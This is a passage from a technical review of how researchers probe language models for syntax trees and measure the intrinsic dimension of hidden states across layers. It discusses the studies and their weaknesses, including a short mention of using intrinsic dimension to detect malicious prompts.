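White and colleagues' kernel probe has no more parameters than the linear probe. With regularisation, which limits the size of the entries in the learned matrix, it recovered significantly more links from multilingual BERT than the linear probe did in all six languages tested, but it had the best distance correlation in only two. The score for links rose from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and they note that the kernel resembles the exponential of a dot product in BERT's attention.

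The formula gives a reason to doubt the first conclusion. The new distance increases whenever $\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert$ does, so it ranks word pairs in the same order, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. The RBF probe therefore produces exactly the trees that its matrix $B$ would give with ordinary distances. A better linear map already existed, and training with the new loss found it. That loss levels off for distant pairs, as White and colleagues note, so training concentrates on close ones. Their result thus resembles that of the perceptron parser, which also recovered more links by giving less weight to long distances.

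### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe might also recover trees from what words mean. Someone who knew that chefs run and food runs out, but knew little grammar, could guess many of the links between words. Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning with Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on this principle and named it after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English sentences with known parse trees with pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the correct tree stayed the same. They trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on normal sentences, using the large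 versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on both the original and the pseudoword versions of the test sentences.

Every model did worse on the nonsense sentences. With the perceptron probe, the share of recovered links fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors and positions. The structural probe gave weaker evidence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlation with that of a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 on normal text to 0.037 on nonsense, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

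These results show that the probes use meaning as well as grammar, but they leave open how much syntax BERT encodes, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about that. The probes were trained on meaningful sentences, so they may have learned to rely on cues that the test removed. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense sentences, but the team had too few pseudowords. BERT's own training data also contained few such words, so some of the drop in performance may come from poorer hidden states.

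Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that even a perfect score would be a modest achievement. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some of them are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 relation types of a standard annotation scheme, there are just over a billion possible trees.

### Direction and type of a link

The distance probe cannot distinguish the trees of "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", since both connect the two nouns to the verb. The depth probe identifies the verb as the head, but not which noun is its subject. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the direction from one word vector to another carries this information.

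Their polar probe learns one linear map $B$ with two objectives. The first is the structural probe's loss. The second pushes the difference vectors $B(h_i-h_j)$ of linked words toward being parallel (cosine similarity 1) when the links have the same relation type, and toward right angles (similarity 0) when the types differ. To classify a new link, the probe compares its vector with the average vector for each type. The closest match, ignoring sign, gives the type, and the sign shows which word is the head.

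Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on BERT-large and two decoders, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how well the angles separate pairs of links of the same type from pairs of different types, on a scale where chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the hidden states without a probe 80%. The structural probe's map evidently loses some information about link types. A polar probe on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, so the result depends on the model's training.

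The labeled attachment score is stricter and counts a link only if its position, direction and type are all correct. It peaked at layer 16 in all three models, at 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama and 60.6 for Mistral. About 128 dimensions were enough. The polar probe recovered about as many unlabeled links as the structural probe, so its second goal added information without making the recovered tree more accurate. All of this evidence is for English.

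The two goals cannot both be met exactly. In "big red bus", both adjectives have the same relation to "bus". If the two links are parallel and each has length 1, "big" and "red" end up at the same point, at a distance of 0 instead of 2. The orthogonal construction avoids this by giving every link its own direction, but then the direction cannot identify the type of relation. The probe's performance despite this conflict suggests that both goals can be met approximately, and that the polar picture describes a tendency in the vectors rather than an exact code.

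### Which links the probe misses

Scores for a whole corpus don't show which kinds of sentence probes fail on. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of both probes on individual links in the same three models. Accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart in the sentence and as the head got deeper in the tree. For heads ten links below the root, a probe did no better than the original hidden states. The predictability of the words had little effect.

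They confirmed this with 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one factor at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates subject and verb without adding another noun. Three words of separation lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the most deeply nested but are adjacent. The probes found inner pairs more reliably than outer ones, so the distance between the words mattered more than the depth of nesting.

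A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors in the tree. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". It did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, presumably because a mismatch with the verb helps rule out the wrong noun. The problem was milder in BERT, where attention runs in both directions. Hewitt's blog post had already shown trees from BERT-large in which the subject and verb stayed close despite several nouns between them, though other links were clearly wrong, such as one from "the" to a verb.

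The chef sentence should expose this kind of error, since "store" sits next to "was". Such errors weaken the claim that the probe recovers hierarchy rather than word order, but don't refute it, because the probes still did far better than a baseline based on word distance alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues name several possible causes. Most links in the training sentences connect adjacent words, which biases the probe towards such links. The models may also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can capture, or may represent some sentences wrongly.

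Diego-Simón and colleagues take the finding about predictability to suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsense than to long links, which seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky results. But a real word that is surprising in its context still has a meaning that can help to place it in the tree, which a pseudoword lacks. The direct test on nonsense is therefore better evidence of how well probes generalise to it.

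Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (August 2026) broke the score down further, by type of link, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained structural probes with $k=64$ at successive points in the residual stream of five models, including BERT-base and two decoders, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B. For BERT-base, they read the stream at the embeddings and after each attention and MLP block, which gives 26 points instead of the usual 12 layers.

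The probe's accuracy varied widely between types of syntactic link. It did best on largely fixed combinations, such as a passive auxiliary with its verb, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". It linked verbs to their objects more accurately than to their subjects. Frequency did not explain the pattern, since these links between clauses are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

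Word distance explained much more. In all five models, average accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words and then almost levelled off. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted the curve for each relation $r$ with

$$\mathrm{accuracy}_r(\delta) \approx a_r + b_r \ln \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the distance in words. The fit was almost perfect for negation and auxiliary verbs, but poor for some others, such as the link between a coordinated word and its "and" or "or". Different relations thus lose accuracy with distance in different ways, and those with similar curves often have similar grammatical roles. Relations in which function words modify nouns formed one broad group, and relations headed by verbs formed most of another.

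The second main predictor was the variety of a relation's heads. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a form of entropy that counts two heads as more different the further apart their word embeddings are. The probe recovered fewer links when the heads were more varied, largely independently of distance. They conjecture that it is harder for attention to locate a head when the possible heads lie in many different directions. That explanation rests on a correlation across about forty relations, and they did not test it by intervening on the attention heads. If the pattern holds, these models encode "depends on" more clearly for some kinds of word than for others, rather than as one uniform distance.

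### The order in which a tree appears

The structural probe can also show at which layer each part of a syntax tree becomes readable. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya and colleagues (2025) combined it with Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, which is the average layer weighted by how much each added layer improves a cumulative probe. They scored the links inside a phrase separately from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", the first group includes the link between "the" and "concert", and the second contains the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir".

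Someya and colleagues used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links around the main verb, for all four sentence patterns tested. They describe this as bottom-up construction. In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth.

Links to the main verb often span more words than links inside a phrase, and Someya and colleagues did not compare links of equal length, so the order in BERT might partly reflect word distance. The GPT-2 result is evidence that distance isn't the whole explanation, because the sentences were the same and Vigneaux and colleagues found that accuracy fell similarly with distance in GPT-2. The evidence for bottom-up construction is therefore stronger for BERT than for transformers in general.

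Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with behaviour. They gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked whether it assigned the correct one a higher probability. BERT-base chose correctly in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, the links around the main verb appeared earlier than usual in BERT-base but later than usual in BERT-large. Someya and colleagues infer that there is a best range of layers for building the sentence's structure. The evidence for this is weak, because the models failed only 16 and 17 times and showed opposite patterns. To show that the timing affects the choice of verb, researchers would need to intervene on the hidden states along the probe's directions.

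## Measuring the shape of a layer without labels: intrinsic dimension

A structural probe needs sentences with known parse trees and can find only what annotators have marked. Researchers can estimate a layer's intrinsic dimension (ID) from its hidden states alone, without first guessing what the layer contains. Advocates of geometric analysis consider this its main advantage. In several language models, the estimated ID peaks, often in the middle layers, and probes for grammar and meaning tend to reach their full accuracy in the same region.

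### Two coordinates on a curled sheet

Locating a speck of ink in a room takes three numbers. If we know the speck is on a loosely curled sheet of paper, we need only two, its distances from the left and bottom edges measured along the sheet. Specks on the sheet therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 2 in a space with an ambient dimension of 3. Similarly, a layer's hidden states may have 4,096 coordinates each and still lie near a curved surface of a few dozen dimensions.

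Principal component analysis would find three dimensions in a curled sheet of paper, even though the sheet is two-dimensional, because it counts the straight directions in which points vary. Estimators of intrinsic dimension (ID) instead use small neighbourhoods of points, where the sheet is almost flat.

The estimated dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A tightly rolled sheet of paper is three-dimensional under a microscope, where its thickness and fibres are visible, but looks like a line from across the room. The estimate is 2 only at scales in between. Data from a neural network have the same problem, because noise distorts the estimate at small scales and curvature distorts it at large ones.

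### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

The TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for each point, where $r_1$ is the distance to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ is the distance to its second nearest.

The derivation rests on the fact that the volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$. Suppose that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. Exactly one other point lies closer than that, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some value $\mu$ if this nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$. The probability is the smaller ball's share of the volume:

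$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \frac{(r_2/\mu)^d}{r_2^{\,d}} = \mu^{-d}.$$

The ratio $\mu$ of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest follows a Pareto law with exponent $d$ and density $d\mu^{-d-1}$. Half of all ratios should exceed $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 on a two-dimensional sheet of paper but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. The distribution of $\mu$ doesn't depend on how densely the points are packed, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

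For $N$ points with ratios $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$, treated as independent, the log-likelihood of a dimension $d$ is

$$N\log d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mu_i.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mu_i}.$$

If four points have ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.40, the natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.336, which add up to 0.663. The estimated dimension is 4/0.663, or about 6.0. Four points are far too few for a real estimate, and studies of transformers use thousands.

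Levina and Bickel's estimator, from 2004, uses more of each point's neighbours. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is the inverse of the mean log ratio:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\log T_k(x)-\log T_j(x)\big)}.$$

For neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the log ratios of the largest distance to the other three are 0.262, 0.167 and 0.080. Their mean is 0.170, and the inverse of that mean gives a local dimension of about 5.9. The estimate uses the inverse because the log ratios get smaller as the dimension grows. Averaging the local estimates over all points gives one number for the layer.

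GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues (2022), deals with noise by looking farther out. If each speck of ink sat slightly above or below the paper, its very nearest neighbours would seem to surround it in three dimensions, while more distant ones would still reveal a sheet. GRIDE therefore compares the distance to neighbour $2k$ with the distance to neighbour $k$. If the density is constant over that larger region, the ratio has the density

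$$f(\mu) = \frac{1}{B(k,k)}\; d\mu^{-d-1}\,\Big[\mu^{-d}\big(1-\mu^{-d}\big)\Big]^{k-1},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. With $k=1$ this reduces to TwoNN's $d\mu^{-d-1}$. For larger $k$ a computer has to find the most likely $d$ numerically. Researchers try a range of values for $k$ and look for a plateau where the estimate hardly changes, which they take to be the right scale. Critics doubt that any of these estimators recovers the true dimension of a layer, but the case for geometry rests mainly on how the estimates rise and fall from layer to layer.

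### Proteins and images

Valeriani and colleagues applied TwoNN to two families of transformers that don't process language. ESM-2 models fill in hidden amino acids in proteins, and Image GPT (iGPT) models predict an image one pixel at a time. To reduce the effect of noise, they computed the estimates on a quarter of each dataset, which moves neighbours farther apart. They also checked the assumption of constant density, which held on average for a point's first six neighbours.

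In the protein models, the ID rose over roughly the first third of the layers to about 20, 25 and 32 in the small, medium and large versions. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and climbed back towards its input value in the last layers. The plateau was almost the same in all three models, although their hidden states ranged in size from 480 to 2,560 numbers. Facco and colleagues had earlier compared protein sequences without a neural network and estimated 6 to 12 dimensions. The rough agreement suggests that the plateau reflects variation among proteins more than the network's design.

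The ID of the image models peaked at similar values, about 25, 28 and 32. In the two larger models, it fell to about 22 around 40% of the way through the layers, then rose to a second, lower peak. Neighbourhoods also changed across these phases. Successive layers of the image models shared about 70% of neighbours during the first peak and about 90% after it. Neighbourhoods changed substantially again in the last layers, where the model converts its representations back to pixels. The protein models had shown the same pattern more sharply.

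The team then used labels for the first time, to find out what the phases meant. For proteins, they looked for remote homologs, which share an ancestor and a similar structure but have very different sequences. At the input, a protein's ten nearest neighbours held no information about remote homology. The overlap with remote homologs reached about 0.8 on the plateau, on a scale from 0 to 1, and dropped to 0.4 by the last hidden layer. For images from 300 classes, the share of neighbours in the same class peaked at the dip in ID, reaching 0.35 in the largest model, compared with about 0.003 expected by chance.

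Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing a layer without labels, which is to plot the ID against depth and take the first low point after the peak. They tried it on ProtT5, another protein model. Other researchers had used its last layer to search for remotely related proteins, and using a plateau layer instead improved accuracy by about 6% without further training. The rule is loose in protein models because the plateau covers more than half the layers. It gives a specific depth in the larger image models, but the ID curve of the smallest has only one peak and no clear dip.

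The proposed explanation is that these transformers behave like autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. They first expand the data into many dimensions, then compress it into a few that carry abstract properties, and finally decode it. Training checkpoints fit this account, since the peak formed early and the protein plateau sank only later. The evidence on language was preliminary. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the ID had three peaks and two low points, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first low point, about 30% of the way through the network.

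### The peak in five language models

The main study of intrinsic dimension in language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025). The team used five decoders of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. All have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The team drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mix of web pages, code, books and papers). Sequences could end mid-sentence, and each was represented by the hidden state of its last token.

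They estimated intrinsic dimension with GRIDE and chose its scale parameter $k$ by eye for each pair of model and corpus, usually about 32, then kept it fixed for all layers. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the curves. The estimates were in the tens, far below the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden states, and every model had a clear peak. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the final layer was lower than the first in all models except OLMo, where the two were equal.

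Two comparisons suggest that the main peak depends on language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning, the ID stayed low in all layers. Over the course of Pythia's training, the ID grew and the peak became more pronounced. They describe the peak as absent from untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint they list is from step 512 of 143,000, so their evidence is from a model with very little training rather than none. Smaller and larger versions of Pythia, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, had peaks of the same form, and the height increased with model size.

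Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the ID peak were often far apart in the first layer, which suggests that the peak layers no longer grouped text by the features of the initial vectors. The neighbourhoods at the peak also resembled those at the peaks of other models. In Pythia and OPT, which have similar maximum IDs, the neighbours in one model largely predicted the neighbours in the other. Some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so this agreement doesn't require a high ID.

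To find out what the peak layers held, the team trained probes on every layer, each a small network with 200 hidden units.

| Task | What the probe must identify | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | drops sharply from the start of the peak or just before |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | drops early, then partly recovers after the peak |
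| Bigram shift | whether two adjacent words have changed places | generally levels off at or near its maximum within the peak |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | same |
| Odd man out | whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | same |

OPT provides the best test of the match between the peak in intrinsic dimension and the probe results. A peak that covers 13 of 32 layers will overlap with many things by chance, but OPT's peak was later and narrower. Its probes for grammar and meaning also levelled off later, and its accuracy on sentence length did not drop until the peak began.

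The selection of tasks weakens the result somewhat. Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks on which probes scored close to the maximum at every layer, and two syntactic tasks, on tree depth and top-level constituents, because their results were hard to interpret. To check the probes, they also trained some on shuffled labels, and these scored at chance. But no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for new sentences, so this check doesn't show how much the probes learned by themselves.

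In all five models, linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also reached their full accuracy within the ID peak and kept it in later layers. The team had located the peaks using unrelated text, so the ID profile predicted where useful features would first appear in other datasets.

The last result relates the peak to the model's quality, measured by its average surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token, so a better model has a lower average. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, surprisal was lower when the peak started earlier (rank correlation 0.65, $p=0.01$). Surprisal also tended to be lower when the peak was higher, but this correlation was not significant at the usual level (−0.46, $p=0.09$). Cheng and colleagues reason that a model which finishes analysing its input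 sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. The 15 points are less independent than the $p$-values imply, because each model's peak began at nearly the same layer for every corpus. The comparison is in effect between five models, one of which has an unusually late peak.

These findings seem to contradict the rule from proteins and images that meaning is found at the low point after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method. They used the last token and trained classifiers, whereas Valeriani and colleagues used the mean over tokens and counted neighbours with the same label. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because classifier accuracy in the language models stayed high after the peak, including in layers at a later low point. A trained probe may detect a property as soon as some direction in the space carries it, while neighbours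 share a label only once that property largely determines the distances between points. If so, the neighbour count would peak later. None of these studies tested this by applying both methods to the same vectors.

### Nested, centre-embedded and ambiguous sentences

Averaging intrinsic dimension over random text shows only that something happens in the middle layers. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of English constructions that linguists regard as simpler and more complex. They applied TwoNN to the last token in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and measured each model's peak intrinsic dimension on ordinary text for reference.

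In the first comparison, the sentences differ only in their conjunctions. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" joins two clauses side by side, while replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. The main test sentences had four clauses. The ID curves for the two types coincided in the early layers, then separated within the reference peak or just before it, except in Qwen, where they separated much earlier. After the curves separated, the nested sentences had the higher ID.

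The second pair contrasts "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". People find the second kind harder because a clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder sentences had the higher ID only up to the reference peak. After the peak the curves merged, and in four models they crossed. Baroni and colleagues point out that only the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause. Since they measured ID at the last token, the reversal may be another effect of nesting.

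The third pair compares ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either woman could have given birth, but replacing "friend" with "boy" leaves only the mother. The ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher ID throughout the network, and the difference was not concentrated at the peak.

The three pairs produced different curves, though they should have looked similar if ID only measured general difficulty. This is the study's best evidence that ID profiles can separate kinds of processing. However, the explanations for each curve were proposed after the results were known. All six models also assigned higher surprisal to the more complex sentences in every dataset, so the unpredictability of the text may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference in ID. Absolute values are hard to compare between datasets because ID largely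 rose with input length.

Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change more predictions for nested sentences than for coordinated ones. In four of the six models, agreement dropped clearly for layers within the reference peak. In Qwen the drop for nested sentences came just after the peak, and in Gemma the drop was larger for coordinated sentences. The other two contrasts showed no such difference. This experiment ties the peak layers to the model's behaviour more directly than a probe can. It shows that these layers matter for nested sentences, but because deleting a layer removes everything it does, it doesn't show that their high dimension is the reason.

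### What counts as a point

The language studies described so far took one point from each sequence. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) instead took every token of a single prompt, so a 1,024-token prompt gave a cloud of 1,024 points at each layer. They measured 2,244 prompts from the Pile in four of the models that Cheng and colleagues had used. The ID again peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the text raised the peak instead of lowering it.

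The two results come from different clouds of points. Tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject and depend on one another, which restricts how they can vary. Shuffling removes those restrictions, so the cloud spreads into more dimensions. The last tokens of thousands of unrelated sequences have little in common even before shuffling, and their ID reflects the variety of the whole corpus. It is typically around 40, compared with around 10 within a prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the reversal along these lines. Whether random text raises or lowers the ID therefore depends on which points are measured.

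The link with surprisal also changes direction. Within each model, prompts with a higher ID had higher average surprisal, and this correlation was present from the early layers on. Viswanathan and colleagues offer a partial explanation from the output layer. If next-token probabilities were spread uniformly over all possible distributions on $D$ tokens, their average entropy would approach

$$\log D - 0.42$$

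for large $D$, so more dimensions would mean more uncertainty. That is a toy case, and in Llama the measured correlation between the log ID of the output scores and the entropy was 0.6. It doesn't conflict with the weak tendency for better models to have higher peaks, because one comparison is between prompts in the same model and the other is between models.

The same team trained a linear classifier to separate malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass safety rules, from harmless ones, using only Llama's ID at each layer. It was right 90% to 94% of the time on three datasets, compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmless examples in one dataset came from the Pile, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell attack prompts from ordinary documents. On another dataset, accuracy fell from 92% to between 59% and 68% when the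 team used prompts of 100 to 500 tokens.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, March 2026) compared six decoders with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 tokens per layer pooled from many Wikipedia passages. TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, at 19.2 to 22.1, although the hidden states had from 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The peak was therefore at most 2.8% of the hidden-state dimension in the smaller models and about 1% in the larger ones. Levina and Bickel's method gave higher peaks on the same vectors, from 23.1 to 29.8.

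Mabrok takes the narrow range as a sign that the peak barely depends on architecture or scale. But in Cheng and colleagues' tests on Pythia, the peak grew with model size, most strongly between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two studies differ in estimator, scale, sample size and what they counted as a point, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across layers has replicated better than any particular value.

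### What advocates conclude from the peak

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a language model first completes a full analysis of its input's grammar and meaning in a distinct phase, rather than refining its representation gradually from input to output. In their account, this analysis needs many dimensions because it has to keep many features available at once, and later layers use the result to predict the next token. In support, they cite two studies by other groups, which found that removing late layers (except the last) harms a model less than removing earlier ones. If this account is right, an ID profile could help engineers choose which layers to fine-tune or prune, and serve as a rough indicator of a model's quality.

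In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) add further evidence from brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. For each layer of four models, they fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the activity in each small region of the brain. Layers with a higher ID predicted that activity better, with average correlations across layers of 0.85 to 0.96. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 of 24 predicted it best, and the hidden states started becoming much more informative about the next token at the same layer.

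Cheng and Antonello infer that a model first composes meaning and then makes predictions, and that brains resemble the first phase. ID and brain prediction would correlate whatever the cause, because both rise and fall in the middle of the network, but the training history makes coincidence less likely. The layer with the highest ID shifted as Pythia learned and settled at layer 13, which also best predicted brain activity. In Pythia, however, the correlation depends on the choice of measure. The participation ratio, a count of straight directions weighted by how much the points vary along them, had almost no correlation with brain prediction in that model (−0.05), despite correlations of 0.82 or more in the three OPT models.

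None of these studies tested how changing a layer's dimension affects the model's language. Cheng and colleagues propose testing this by constraining the dimension of different layers while the model processes text. Their interpretation also concerns how models analyze text in general, whereas Joshi and colleagues measured ID in models that had to choose one answer to a question.

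## How geometry changes as a model settles on an answer

Joshi and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where a language model must produce one of a few known answers at a known place in the text. This let them compare the shape of each layer's representations with how well that layer already predicted the answer. They argue that intrinsic dimension (ID) rises while a model works out the context and falls as it commits to an option. Their results support the rise and fall fairly well, but they give weaker support for its link to the decision, and some of the evidence against that link comes from their own tables.

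### The multiple-choice experiment

One question from COPA, a test of causal reasoning, asks for the more plausible effect of "The woman betrayed her friend". In option A the friend sent her a greeting card, and in option B the friend cut off contact. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the next token should be B. Joshi and colleagues shuffled the options so that a model would gain nothing from a bias towards one letter. They used ten datasets in this format, covering causal reasoning, film reviews, news topics, grammar and four groups of subjects from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions.

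The 28 models are open-weight decoders with 14 million to 13 billion parameters. For every question, the team saved two vectors for the last token at each layer, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP block had added to it. This gave two clouds of points per layer for each dataset, with 1,000 points per cloud for COPA and 3,018 for the science and mathematics part of MMLU (MMLU-STEM). The main estimates come from GRIDE, used here with the distances to each point's 20th and 40th neighbours. The other estimators the team tried showed similar trends.

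To measure how close a layer was to the answer, they used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. A decoder normally turns only its final hidden state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

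*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options A yellow, B grey, C blue and D pink. Suppose that at layer 15 the lens gives the four letters scores of 2.1, 2.3, 2.0 and 2.2. B is slightly ahead, so layer 15 counts as wrong. If the scores at layer 28 are 9.0, 4.1, 3.8 and 4.0, a softmax over the four letters gives A a probability of 98%, and layer 28 counts as right. A layer's accuracy is the share of questions on which its lens prediction is correct.

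Joshi and colleagues report this accuracy for the residual stream, which carries the accumulated context. The choice is sensible, but it means their clearest ID curve and their accuracy curve are computed from different vectors.

### The rise and fall

In the MLP outputs, intrinsic dimension (ID) rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then declined. Joshi and colleagues call this a "hunchback" shape. ID changed more smoothly and gradually in the residual stream. Most estimates were between about 5 and 37, although most of the models have hidden states with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Models of different sizes had similar curves when plotted against relative depth.

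On MMLU, the sharpest increase in lens accuracy always came after the ID peak. On COPA, the peak was sharp and accuracy rose decisively as ID fell. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model compresses its information just before it forms a confident prediction. They consider the order of the two events only a weak hint of a causal relation.

The order alone is not very strong evidence of a connection. If ID usually peaks around the middle layers and the lens can usually read an answer only in later ones, accuracy will rise after the peak on almost any task, even if the two are unrelated. A better test is whether the peak and the rise in accuracy shift together when the task or the model changes.

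Joshi and colleagues claim that the hump appears only where accuracy rises well above chance. But in their appendix, they report the hump in all their experiments on real-world datasets, for a wide range of models. Many of those models performed at about the level of guessing. All four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 48% and 51% on COPA, where chance is 50%, and none of the models in the results table beat the 70% baseline on the grammar dataset. If the hump occurs in models that cannot do the task, it may reflect how decoders process any prompt rather than how they reach an answer.

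Across the 28 models, the ID of the last layer's MLP output also fell as the prompt included more worked examples. In a separate test with up to 50 solved sums in the prompt, Pythia models generally became more accurate as their final-layer ID fell. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception, and smaller models lost accuracy after a certain number of examples. Joshi and colleagues take the lower ID to mean that examples help a model compress its input into a form ready for a decision.

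A simpler explanation is that examples teach the model the answer format. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo 7B Instruct put nearly all its probability on the predicted letter when the prompt contained three examples but not when it contained none, although its overall accuracy was similar. When a model puts nearly all its probability on letters, its last layer has fewer predictions to distinguish, so its final vectors could vary in fewer ways even if it chooses no better.

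### Exceptions in the same results

The first difficulty is MMLU-STEM, where the intrinsic dimension curve was flatter than COPA's and accuracy rose steadily through the layers with no prominent compression phase. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, saying that COPA requires reasoning while MMLU-STEM mainly requires retrieving facts. But the sample MMLU question in their appendix asks why Mars has no strong greenhouse effect although its atmosphere is almost entirely carbon dioxide, which also seems to require causal reasoning.

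The datasets also differ in the number of options per question, which is two in COPA and four in MMLU, and in prompt length, with MMLU-STEM prompts more than four times as long on average. Baroni and colleagues found that ID largely rose with input length, so prompt length alone could change the curve. The six Llama models were also less accurate on MMLU-STEM, averaging 42% (chance is 25%), than on COPA, where they averaged 74% (chance is 50%). A flatter curve might simply mean that the models didn't clearly favor one option on more of the questions.

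Pythia's arithmetic results show yet another relation between ID and accuracy. The prompts were sums such as "What is 23 plus 14?", and the model had to produce the answer without options to choose from. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after ID reached a low. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a more gradual form of compression. But here accuracy rises while ID is increasing, whereas accuracy that rises after a peak does so while ID is falling. If both patterns count as support for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. The comparison is not exact, because the arithmetic results use ID in the residual stream rather than in the MLP outputs.

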